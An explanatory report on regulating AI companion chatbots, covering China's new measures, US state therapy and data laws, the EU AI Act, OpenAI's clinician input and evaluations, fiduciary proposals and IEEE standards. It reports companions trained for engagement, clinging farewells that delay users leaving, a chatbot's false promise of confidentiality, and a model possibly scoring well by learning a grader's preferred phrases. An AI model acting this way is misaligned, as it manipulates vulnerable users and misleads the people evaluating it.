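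Even a small service needs an assessment at launch. It also needs one if new technology causes a major change, if the service may threaten national security or the public interest, or if the regulator requests one. Lantern carries out the assessment itself. The assessment must cover the company's safety measures, training data, response to users in extreme situations, and protection of children and elderly people. The report also includes the number of users, their ages, the time they spend on the service, complaints, and earlier safety problems.

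The provincial regulator reviews such reports every year, shares information from them with other departments and can inspect the company's premises. Lantern must separately file its algorithm under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. App stores have to check the assessment and the filing, and if an app breaks the rules they must display a warning or refuse, suspend or remove it. This gives the measures considerable force, because an app removed from the stores can't easily find new users.

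Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, which may appear only indirectly, for instance in figures on usage time. The listed subjects also omit reward models, so Lantern could describe its training data accurately without explaining that it scored replies by how long they kept people talking. The measures do not require the report to be independently audited or published, so users have to trust both the company and the regulator.

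The fines are small. Lantern would pay at most 0.1 yuan per registered user, and that maximum would apply only if the violation endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. However, other laws with heavier penalties take precedence, and regulators can order a provider to stop the service in serious cases.

### Detecting dependence means watching for it

Some of these protections need very little information. The two-hour reminder needs only a clock, and a simple program can recognise "goodbye". But to detect distress, software has to interpret what people write. To recognise dependence, it may also have to compare conversations over weeks and detect that Mina has stopped mentioning her friends.

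The final text no longer orders providers to assess each user's emotions and dependence. Providers must still have the ability to warn of excessive dependence, identify users' safety risks promptly and report on how they recognise extreme situations. A provider that never assessed its users' emotions or dependence would have trouble meeting these duties.

Suppose 300,000 people use Lantern in a month and 300 of them are in immediate danger. A filter that catches 90% of those 300 and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 270 correct alerts and 2,997 false ones. If Lantern acted on every alert, more than nine in ten calls would be about someone who was not in immediate danger. These figures are invented, but false alarms will outnumber correct ones whenever the danger is rare enough and the filter is only moderately precise.

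Lantern would therefore want employees to read flagged conversations before calling anyone. This would prevent many mistaken calls, but it would show staff the most intimate messages on the service. A correct call can also do harm. Mina's emergency contact might be the husband she is afraid of, and a teenager's father might learn from the call that his son is gay.

The provider's software already processes each message to produce a reply, so an automatic check that stores no result adds little intrusion. The greater danger is a lasting record that labels someone as suicidal or dependent. The measures require providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, but they set no time limit for keeping such labels and do not specifically prohibit using them for other purposes. Character.AI kept risk scores for users it had flagged, and the pending sale of its platform in bankruptcy could pass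 them to a new owner.

Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the measures use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people, and propose also considering their mental condition. Age is a crude standard, since a bereaved 40-year-old may need more protection than a contented pensioner. But their proposal would require providers to learn more about users' mental health. Cui, in Legal Daily's *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), would instead give users separate settings for the features that most affect emotional attachment. Mina could make her captain less affectionate without anyone diagnosing her, although people who are already dependent may be the least likely to use such a setting.

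### Values set by the state

The list of prohibited content begins with politics. Chatbots may not produce material that harms national security or honour, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own) or violates the "core socialist values". These are twelve official values, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Training data must also conform to these values. Much of this repeats China's 2023 rules on generative AI, but with companion chatbots the restrictions apply to conversations in which people share private thoughts.

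If Mina told her captain that the police had closed her unregistered church, he could probably sympathise, but he might not be able to agree that the police were wrong, because the measures also prohibit content that conducts "illegal religious activities". A cautious provider would make him change the subject, and Mina might mistake the legal restriction for the captain's own opinion.

*价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026) compares the Chinese draft with laws in New York and California. Xin argues that American law treats AI as a neutral tool, leaves users to decide about their relationships and intervenes mainly to prevent suicide, while China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the system. The contrast is useful, but a chatbot without state-set values still isn't neutral. Chai chose engagement as its chatbots' aim, and its users had no more say in that choice than Mina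 has in the core socialist values.

Political control is nevertheless harder to escape, because a user who dislikes one company's aims can look for another provider, whereas the state's limits apply to every lawful service in the country. The measures mostly prohibit content and do not order companions to promote the Party, but users' trust would make companions persuasive if the state ever used them for that purpose. Another country could adopt the exit rule and the consent rule for training without the political restrictions.

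The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has no separate rules for companion chatbots but covers them through general rules on manipulation and transparency. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. From 2 August 2026, it requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A clinging farewell that delays someone by a minute would probably not count as significant harm, though it could break China's exit rule. The act does not require two-hour reminders or calls to relatives, and its duty to inform people about emotion recognition covers inferences from biometric data such as voice, not from text alone. Its maximum fine for prohibited manipulation,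 €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, is far higher than China's.

### The large platforms withdraw

The companies behind China's leading AI assistants responded by closing the feature that let users create or talk to custom characters. Tencent removed it from Yuanbao on 30 June, and Doubao and Qwen announced that theirs would end on 15 July. The general assistants stayed available. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had 166 million, according to Just Security.

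Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, attributed the closures to compliance costs and uncertainty in National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026). He said that people understand "emotion" differently and that private one-to-one conversations are hard to supervise. In Nandu N Video's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026), Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said that providers had no numerical standard for when a chatbot is inducing addiction or when a person should step in, and that platforms could not easily check every character their users had made.

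Some users lost companions they cared about. One woman had cloned the voice of her boyfriend, who died in a car accident in late June, and entered his personality and their shared memories. She received the closure notice four days after she finished, and told China Newsweek that it felt like losing him again (*“擦边”，一夜终结*, 2026). Another user noticed in April that her "gentle older sister" companion had turned cold and was refusing hugs. Replika's users had noticed a similar change in 2023.

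Doubao gave twelve days' notice and said users could not view or recover the data after 15 October. The measures require advance notice but set no minimum period, so twelve days was probably enough. Doubao's owner, ByteDance, directed people to its companion app Maoxiang, where the mode for minors offered only four characters, all tutors or homework helpers. Just Security notes that children can still get around China's real-name checks by registering with an adult's identity number or phone number.

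Smaller apps responded less consistently. Nandu's reporters tested several in April and May and found sexualised characters and a youth mode that anyone could skip. Officials in Hangzhou then had EchoMe removed from app stores, and MoMood suspended its service, both before the measures took effect. After 15 July, another app, Miaowu, had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July the national regulator announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. Nandu N Video reported that the campaign targets AI characters that produce suggestive content. The measures may push some users of Doubao and Qwen from large, cautious companies to less careful ones, such as the maker of Miaowu.

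## Clinicians, fiduciaries and standards bodies as supervisors

California and China regulate companion chatbots as products. Another approach would hold the chatbots' providers to the standards of therapists, doctors and lawyers, who also hear people's secrets. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), a licensed therapist has specialised training, follows a code of ethics, must report certain risks of harm and answers to a state board. These obligations all fall on one person, whereas a companion provider may have one employee who understands psychology, another who runs the database and an executive who decides what to reward in training. The provider would therefore need to make someone responsible for each obligation.

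| Obligation | What it means for a therapist | Who could bear it at a companion provider |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Training, a licence and continuing education | Individual staff, who can hold licences; the system can only pass tests |
| Confidentiality | Keeping clients' disclosures private, with legal exceptions | The company, which controls the log, and any employee who can read it |
| Loyalty | Putting the client's interests first | The company, which chooses the aims of training |
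| Record keeping | Accurate notes, stored securely | The company |
| Complaints | Clients can go to a licensing board | The company can receive complaints, but an outside body would have to judge them |
| Loss of licence | The board can end the therapist's career | Individual staff; a company has no licence to lose unless a law creates one |

A chatbot can bear very little of this responsibility. When the therapist character on Character.AI promised confidentiality, only the company could have kept the promise. Licensing staff doesn't solve the problem either, because a provider's psychologist could lose her licence for misconduct, but executives who overrule her good advice have no licence to lose.

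### Therapy law in Illinois

Illinois has applied professional licensing to AI most directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* forbids any person or company to offer therapy to the public in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 1 August 2025, according to *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), a release from the state's licensing department (IDFPR). The department can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

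Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but may not let it talk to clients therapeutically, make treatment decisions or detect emotions. If a therapist records or transcribes a session for AI to process, the client must first receive a written explanation and agree to that use. Accepting general terms of use does not count as agreement.

The act defines therapy as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" could cover a companion whose provider advertises better emotional wellbeing, as Luka did with Replika. But the act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a provider could argue that its app qualifies. The act also exempts peer support, but only from people who have lived through mental illness or addiction, which rules out a chatbot. A provider that sells "a friend who listens"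 and avoids the word "therapy" would probably remain outside the act, even if users tell the chatbot what they would tell a therapist.

Such a provider also avoids the duty of confidentiality. The act protects communications with licensed professionals and the records those professionals keep. It would protect Mina if she told a therapist in Chicago that she can't face work, but not if she typed the same words to her sea captain chatbot.

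Nevada has a similar ban. It forbids AI systems to provide mental healthcare or claim that they can, with fines of up to $15,000, according to a comparison of several states' laws by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, a licensing body.

### Utah's limits on data and advertising

Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates what their suppliers do with conversations. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers a generative chatbot if it holds conversations like those between a client and a therapist, and if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The second condition excludes many companion chatbots, but a disclaimer does not exempt a chatbot if the rest of the app suggests that it can do these things.

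A supplier may not sell users' messages or share them with third parties. It may pass health information to a contractor whose service the chatbot needs to work, provided both companies follow federal health privacy rules. Read literally, this exception covers only health information. A supplier that rents its language model could therefore send "My antidepressants make me sleepy" to the model's owner, but not "Which trails suit a beginner?" A court would probably avoid this odd result. The chapter also has no exception for selling the whole business, so a buyer in a bankruptcy like Character.AI's might have trouble acquiring Utah users' chats.

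The chatbot may advertise a product during a conversation if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsorship. The supplier may not use what people write to decide whether to show them an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it. This ban goes beyond Meta's promise to exclude certain topics, because it covers loneliness, debt and grief as well as health. However, a supplier may use people's messages to decide when to advertise the chatbot itself. It could wait until Mina writes "You're the only one I can talk to" and then offer her a premium subscription.

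These rules restrict sharing and advertising but not training. The chapter therefore allows a supplier to train its own model on Mina's messages, because doing so doesn't share them with anyone. The state can fine a supplier up to $2,500 per violation and ask a court to make it give up money it earned unlawfully.

The Utah Code's section *Mental health chatbots* comes closest to a licence for a company. It gives suppliers a defence against certain charges of breaking the state's professional licensing rules. To use the defence, a supplier must file a written policy with the state and follow it. The policy must explain how licensed therapists take part in development and review, and how the supplier tests that its chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed human. It must also describe how the supplier "prioritizes user mental health and safety over engagement metrics or profit".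 The supplier must document its base models, training data and data sharing.

A company like Chai could hardly file such a policy honestly while training its chatbot to increase screen time. But filing is voluntary, and a supplier that breaks its policy loses only the defence, unless it has also broken another rule. Suppliers can conduct the required safety reviews internally. The section also states that it does not recognise any chatbot as a licensed therapist, so it gives no licensing board the power to stop a chatbot from practising.

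### Advice that a company can ignore

The American Psychological Association represents psychologists and has no authority over chatbot providers. In its advisory, it recommends that people not use chatbots in place of a qualified professional and that lawmakers ban chatbots from posing as one. It also calls for independent audits of any model intended for mental health support before release, and regular human review of a representative sample of conversations afterwards.

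The advisory leaves some of the trade-offs in this advice unresolved. Human review would catch faults that automated tests miss, but it would expose more of people's private messages to strangers. The association also recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users do not imagine a continuous relationship, but several users whom Chiu and Foote interviewed would have seen that as a loss.

Psychologists do have evidence that providers lack, because they see some users outside the app. In April 2026 the association surveyed 1,242 psychologists about patients who used chatbots. According to epocrates, 68% of the clinicians describing such patients said the patients felt supported or validated, 36% had patients who had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions among their patients. These figures are shares of clinicians who had seen a problem at least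 once, not shares of patients who had it. Only 6.3% of the psychologists invited took part, and those with worrying cases may have been more willing to respond.

OpenAI pays closer attention to clinicians, but it does not have to follow their advice. In October 2025 it formed a council of researchers and doctors, which it introduced in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025). Members meet with the company regularly and had already helped it word the messages it sends parents when a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions.

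Within months, the council and the company disagreed about a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT write erotica. In January 2026 the members unanimously objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared users would become emotionally dependent and children would get around the age checks. OpenAI's age detection had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million underage weekly users. The company had already told the council it intended to go ahead.

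OpenAI postponed the feature in early March and then shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The advisers may well have influenced the outcome, but their unanimous objection had not been enough in January. A hospital's ethics committee can also lack formal authority, but a doctor who ignores it may have to justify the decision to a licensing board, whereas OpenAI's executives have no such board.

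### What OpenAI's clinicians measured

OpenAI also draws on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 of them helped with an update to GPT-5, described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated replies or commented on the company's approach. Outside experts reviewed OpenAI's detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, which the company used to train the model and measure its progress.

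Clinicians compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 replies. A separate automated test compared the updated model with the August version of GPT-5.

| Subject of the conversation | Replies clinicians rated | Fall in undesired replies, compared with GPT-4o | Automated compliance score, August GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% to 92% |
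| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 507 | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The reductions are relative. If clinicians had rejected 50 of every 100 GPT-4o replies about emotional reliance, they would have rejected 29 from the updated model. OpenAI chose hard conversations, so neither test shows how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

The automated scores improved much more than the clinicians' ratings. On emotional reliance, non-compliant replies fell from 50% to 3% in the automated test, a 94% reduction, compared with a 42% reduction in the clinicians' comparison. The tests used different earlier models, which may explain much of the gap. But OpenAI trained the model on the same guides that define a compliant reply, so a model could also score well on the automated test by learning the guides' preferred phrases. Clinicians can notice when a reply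 uses those phrases but misses the point.

The clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of ratings. How good this is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, and κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If clinicians approved half the replies, chance would produce 50% agreement and κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54, indicating moderate agreement. If they approved 80%, chance would produce 68% agreement and κ would be at most 0.28. Either way, competent professionals often disagreed about what a good reply was, which would make it difficult to discipline a company for a single bad one.

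All these figures measure replies, not whether people slept better, saw more of their friends or found a therapist. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. A clinical trial could follow such people for months, with their consent, and compare how they fare with different versions of the chatbot.

Clinicians have also helped OpenAI decide when ChatGPT should create safety summaries, which carry signs of danger from one conversation into later ones, and how long it should take them into account. A therapist makes similar decisions about notes, but a client can complain to a licensing board about how the therapist handled them. People who say ChatGPT harmed their mental health have gone to court instead, and OpenAI says a judge has combined a number of their cases into one California proceeding.

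### Companies as information fiduciaries

Clinical licensing applies only to services that resemble treatment, but a fiduciary duty could also cover ordinary companionship. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act in another person's interests because that person depends on the fiduciary's judgement.

In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold sensitive personal data as "information fiduciaries". These companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and cannot monitor what they do. Balkin argued that the companies should therefore owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, although narrower ones than a doctor's. They could still earn money from data, but could not win people's trust and then use the data against them.

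The American legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that loyalty to users would conflict with the duties directors already owe to shareholders. They also doubted that a company could be loyal to users if its business model depended on holding their attention and exploiting their data. A doctor may occasionally profit from giving a patient bad advice, whereas such a company has a conflict of interest in nearly every interaction. They feared that calling these companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from changing the business model.

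A provider's loyalty to its users can conflict with its revenue when it earns more the longer they stay. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a companion's promise of "one more thing" drew an average of 3.37 extra messages after a goodbye. If a provider's companions made that promise at a million goodbyes a day, and each extra message earned a tenth of a cent from advertising, the provider would make about $3,370 more a day, or $1.2 million a year. A loyal provider would give up this money, because the users wanted to leave.

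A statute requiring loyalty to users would resolve the conflict with shareholders, because directors may not break the law to increase profits. Giving up the $1.2 million would be a cost of complying. The argument about the business model is harder to answer. Even with a ban on clinging farewells, the provider would still gain by keeping people online through hundreds of other choices, such as when to send notifications and how warm to make each reply, and a court could not examine them all.

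### Recent arguments for a duty of loyalty

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companion providers in particular might owe users fiduciary duties because they control the chatbot's character, memory and limits, users cannot check whether they are acting in users' interests, and users rely on them more as they invest time and feelings. Lange accepts that power over someone's welfare is not enough, since employers have it without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary must also undertake to act for the other person. In Lange's view, a provider does this by designing a product that expresses constant concern for the user and invites reliance, and it could not cancel the undertaking in its terms of service.

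This argument is more convincing for some apps than others. Luka sold Replika as a friend that could improve people's wellbeing, which sounds like a promise to act for them. Many people use Chai to write interactive fiction, and a fictional character's affection is not obviously such a promise by the company. Lange also acknowledges a rival theory that fiduciary duties are only the contract terms people would have agreed on if they had bargained. If that theory is right, providers could probably remove much of the duty through their terms of service.

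When one company trains the model and another runs the app, Lange assigns each duty to the company that controls what the duty covers. The company that sets the training goals owes loyalty, and the one that handles monitoring and updates owes care and good faith. A provider can breach these duties without harming anyone, whereas California's SB 243 lets users sue only after an injury.

Fiduciary law offers three responses to a conflict of interest, and Lange applies them to AI. The conflicted party can eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop acting in the conflicted role. A companion provider could eliminate part of the conflict by charging a flat fee and removing engagement from its training signals, though it would still want people to renew. It could neutralise the conflict by showing engagement figures to the finance team but not to the people who train and approve models. If neither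 worked, it would have to stop offering companionship to the people concerned.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, would allow engagement as a goal but place it below the user's best interests. Erickson assigns this duty to the companies that design and deploy a chatbot, which answers the objection that a tool cannot be loyal. Erickson also wants chatbots to disclose conflicts of interest. Disclosure works reasonably well when a chatbot recommends a loan from a company that pays its provider. It would help Mina less if her captain told her that his owner earns more when she stays up, because she might trust him more for admitting it.

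Neither author has shown that a court would accept these duties today, and Erickson says that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty to its users. Lawmakers would also have to decide who may judge a user's best interests. Erickson warns against overbearing chatbots and suggests that a chatbot could still give people information about vaping or gambling while explaining the risks.

### A legal privilege for conversations with AI

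A privilege lets someone keep certain communications out of legal proceedings, such as a lawyer's advice to a client. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an "AI privilege" in June 2025. A month earlier, in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge had ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. That autumn, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. Removing names would not have hidden everyone in them, because a detail such as being an island's only vet can identify a person.

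Courts have also treated a person's own chats as evidence. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that a criminal defendant could not claim lawyer-client privilege for his exchanges with Claude about his case, because Claude is not a lawyer and the provider's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality.

Suppose Mina sues her employer for unfair dismissal, and its lawyers demand her conversations with the captain to show that she hated the job anyway. A privilege could let her refuse, but it would not stop the provider from reading the conversations, training on them or using them to choose advertisements, because the provider can do all of this without going to court. Preventing those uses would take a duty of confidentiality or limits like Utah's. Without such protection, a privilege is also harder to obtain, because courts are reluctant to recognise one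 for words that a third party is free to read and reuse.

Erickson compares a chatbot's duties to lawyer-client privilege but would let the provider disclose information in extraordinary circumstances such as criminal investigations. This would be a duty of confidentiality rather than a true privilege, and the difference matters most when prosecutors want the information.

A badly designed privilege could protect providers from their users. Families who sued Character.AI needed the conversations to show what its chatbots had written. Any privilege should therefore belong to the user, or to the family after a death, and a provider should not be able to invoke it against them. It would also need an exception for lawsuits like the New York Times's, in which the conversations are evidence of what the system produces and the users' secrets are irrelevant. A court could then limit who sees the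 conversations and require careful removal of identifying details.

### The IEEE standards on emulated empathy

IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, has written two documents on "emulated empathy", meaning a system's imitation of aspects of human empathy. IEEE (2024) covers the development, use and retirement of any system that does this. Its offshoot, IEEE 7014.1, covers general-purpose AI sold as companions, partners or assistants. The association's board approved IEEE 7014.1 in February 2026, and IEEE lists it as active.

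IEEE 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", which advises companies but sets no mandatory requirements. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the standard's 29 recommendations. They call on companies to be open about the system being a machine, protect children by design, respect intimate data, and avoid flattery and engagement tricks. They also cover sexual interaction, chatbots that imitate the dead, and a provider's fiduciary responsibility. The recommendations apply from the first design to the service's shutdown.

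Andrew McStay leads the lab and chaired the group that wrote the document, so the lab's description of it is naturally favourable. About 70 people from many countries took part. The lab says companies can "build and audit against" the document and courts can cite it as evidence of reasonable design, but names no provider that has adopted it. The document was published only on 12 June 2026, so providers have had little time to adopt it.

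Recommendations like these can become binding indirectly. A business customer could write them into a contract, a lawmaker could refer to them in a statute, or a judge in a negligence case could ask why a provider ignored them. Some are easy to check. An auditor can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine. Checking whether a company designs "for wellbeing, not time-on-app" is harder, because the auditor would need the company's reward signals, its product tests and a measure of users' wellbeing, which most providers have never collected.
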